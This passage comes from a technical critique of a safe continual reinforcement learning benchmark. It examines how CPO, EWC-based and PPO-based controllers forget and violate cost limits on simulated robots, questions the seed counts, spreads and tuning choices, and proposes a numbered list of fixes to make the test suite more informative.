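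Coursey and colleagues also compared the cost curves of PPO+EWC, CPO and Safe EWC over a whole run. All three had more violations at the start of a phase, although the safety rule never changed. This supports their recommendation that future algorithms should explicitly preserve safety.

### Seeds, spreads and tuning

Each result is an average over five seeds, and such averages can be unstable. With the half-cheetah's front leg missing, CPO's total cost fell from 630 in the 2025 paper to 39 in the 2026 paper, while Safe EWC's rose from 17 to 359, reversing their safety ranking. New hyperparameters may account for some of this, but Safe EWC's 2026 figure had a standard deviation of 613, so one or two bad runs could have produced it. All four averages are within the cost limit if the conversion above is right.

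CPO's ant results are the same in both papers apart from rounding, so they almost certainly come from the same runs and can't serve as a replication.

The published spreads for the arm can't be compared directly with those for the running robots, although Coursey and colleagues describe both in the same way. The arm's spreads pool seeds and jobs, but each spread for the running robots equals the simple average of the three conditions' standard deviations. For example, PPO's ±559 on the half-cheetah is the average of 583, 284 and 811.

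The overall averages weight each condition equally, even though the robot is intact for half the run. On the half-cheetah, the intact condition also produced about 90% of PPO's summed cost across the three conditions, so the total-cost column mostly measures how fast the intact robot ran.

Tuning gave the EWC methods an advantage because their settings were chosen for coping with a change. Coursey and colleagues ran 50 tuning trials, using shorter phases than in the final experiments. They tuned PPO and the safe methods only on the first condition, which was an intact robot or a single job. They tuned PPO+EWC on the first two conditions, including a test of how well it remembered the first, and used the same settings for Safe EWC and CF-EWC.

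The tuning was otherwise sensible because the search excluded later conditions. It would have been fairer if every algorithm had used the same two conditions.

Their case against replay is weaker. They treat the memory failures on the ant and the arm as a limitation of the approach, but 5 million ant observations of 105 numbers each take about 2 GB at four bytes per number. Even with a second copy of the observations and five seeds running at once, the total would be about 21 GB, and their computer had 256 GB. The problem was probably in the implementation. Their version also used old data with PPO, an on-policy algorithm, and they recommend testing replay with off-policy algorithms.

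### Limits that Coursey and colleagues acknowledge

They tested only well-known on-policy algorithms and recommend testing off-policy and offline methods too. They didn't study hard constraints, gradual changes or imperfect detection of changes. Subtle changes may require less adaptation but be harder to detect, which could cause problems for methods like EWC that need to know when a phase ends.

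Choosing a suitable task is also hard. Controllers adapt too easily to new dynamics in simple environments such as CartPole, so these environments reveal little about continual learning. Safe Continual World, by contrast, may be prohibitively difficult, though some of that difficulty may come from the cost limit and be easy to remove.

Finally, they ask when continual learning is necessary, since CPPO-PID and other PPO-based methods forgot relatively little on the half-cheetah. The study lacks reference controllers that would help answer this, such as a frozen policy and one that relearns from scratch.

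### Changes that would make the suite more informative

The environments are worth keeping, and most of the problems are fixable without new robots. In rough order of importance:

1. Publish the return, cost and length of every episode, with the change points marked. This would settle the unit of total cost and let others measure the spikes without rerunning anything.
2. Count each fallen mug once and set a limit on how often it may fall, such as one episode in 100. Before using the limit, check that PPO exceeds it on every job and that some controller can meet it while succeeding. On the button, where PPO rarely disturbed the mug, the mug may need to stand closer to the arm's path.
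3. Lower the half-cheetah's speed limit when a leg is missing, so that the constraint matters in all eight phases, and tell the controller the new limit. The ant's limit can stay as it is.
4. Compare PPO, PPO+EWC, PPO-Lag and a combination of PPO-Lag and EWC, with the same network and the same tuning. These four would show separately what the safety method and the memory method do to forgetting. The combination is missing from the study, although Coursey and colleagues suggest extending Lagrangian methods in this way.
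5. Run TRPO without a cost limit to find out why CPO forgets so much.
6. Swap the front and back injuries in half the runs, and add a schedule in which each injury returns more than once.
7. Report forgetting and cost for each condition, along with the positive-part violation after every change. Don't calculate forgetting for a controller that hasn't learned the condition.
8. Use at least ten seeds. A half-cheetah run takes 4–6 hours on a CPU, so five more seeds for all eight algorithms would take 160–240 hours of running time, and many of the runs can go in parallel. The ant and the arm take 12–14 hours per run, so it makes sense to fix the arm's cost limit before paying for more seeds there.
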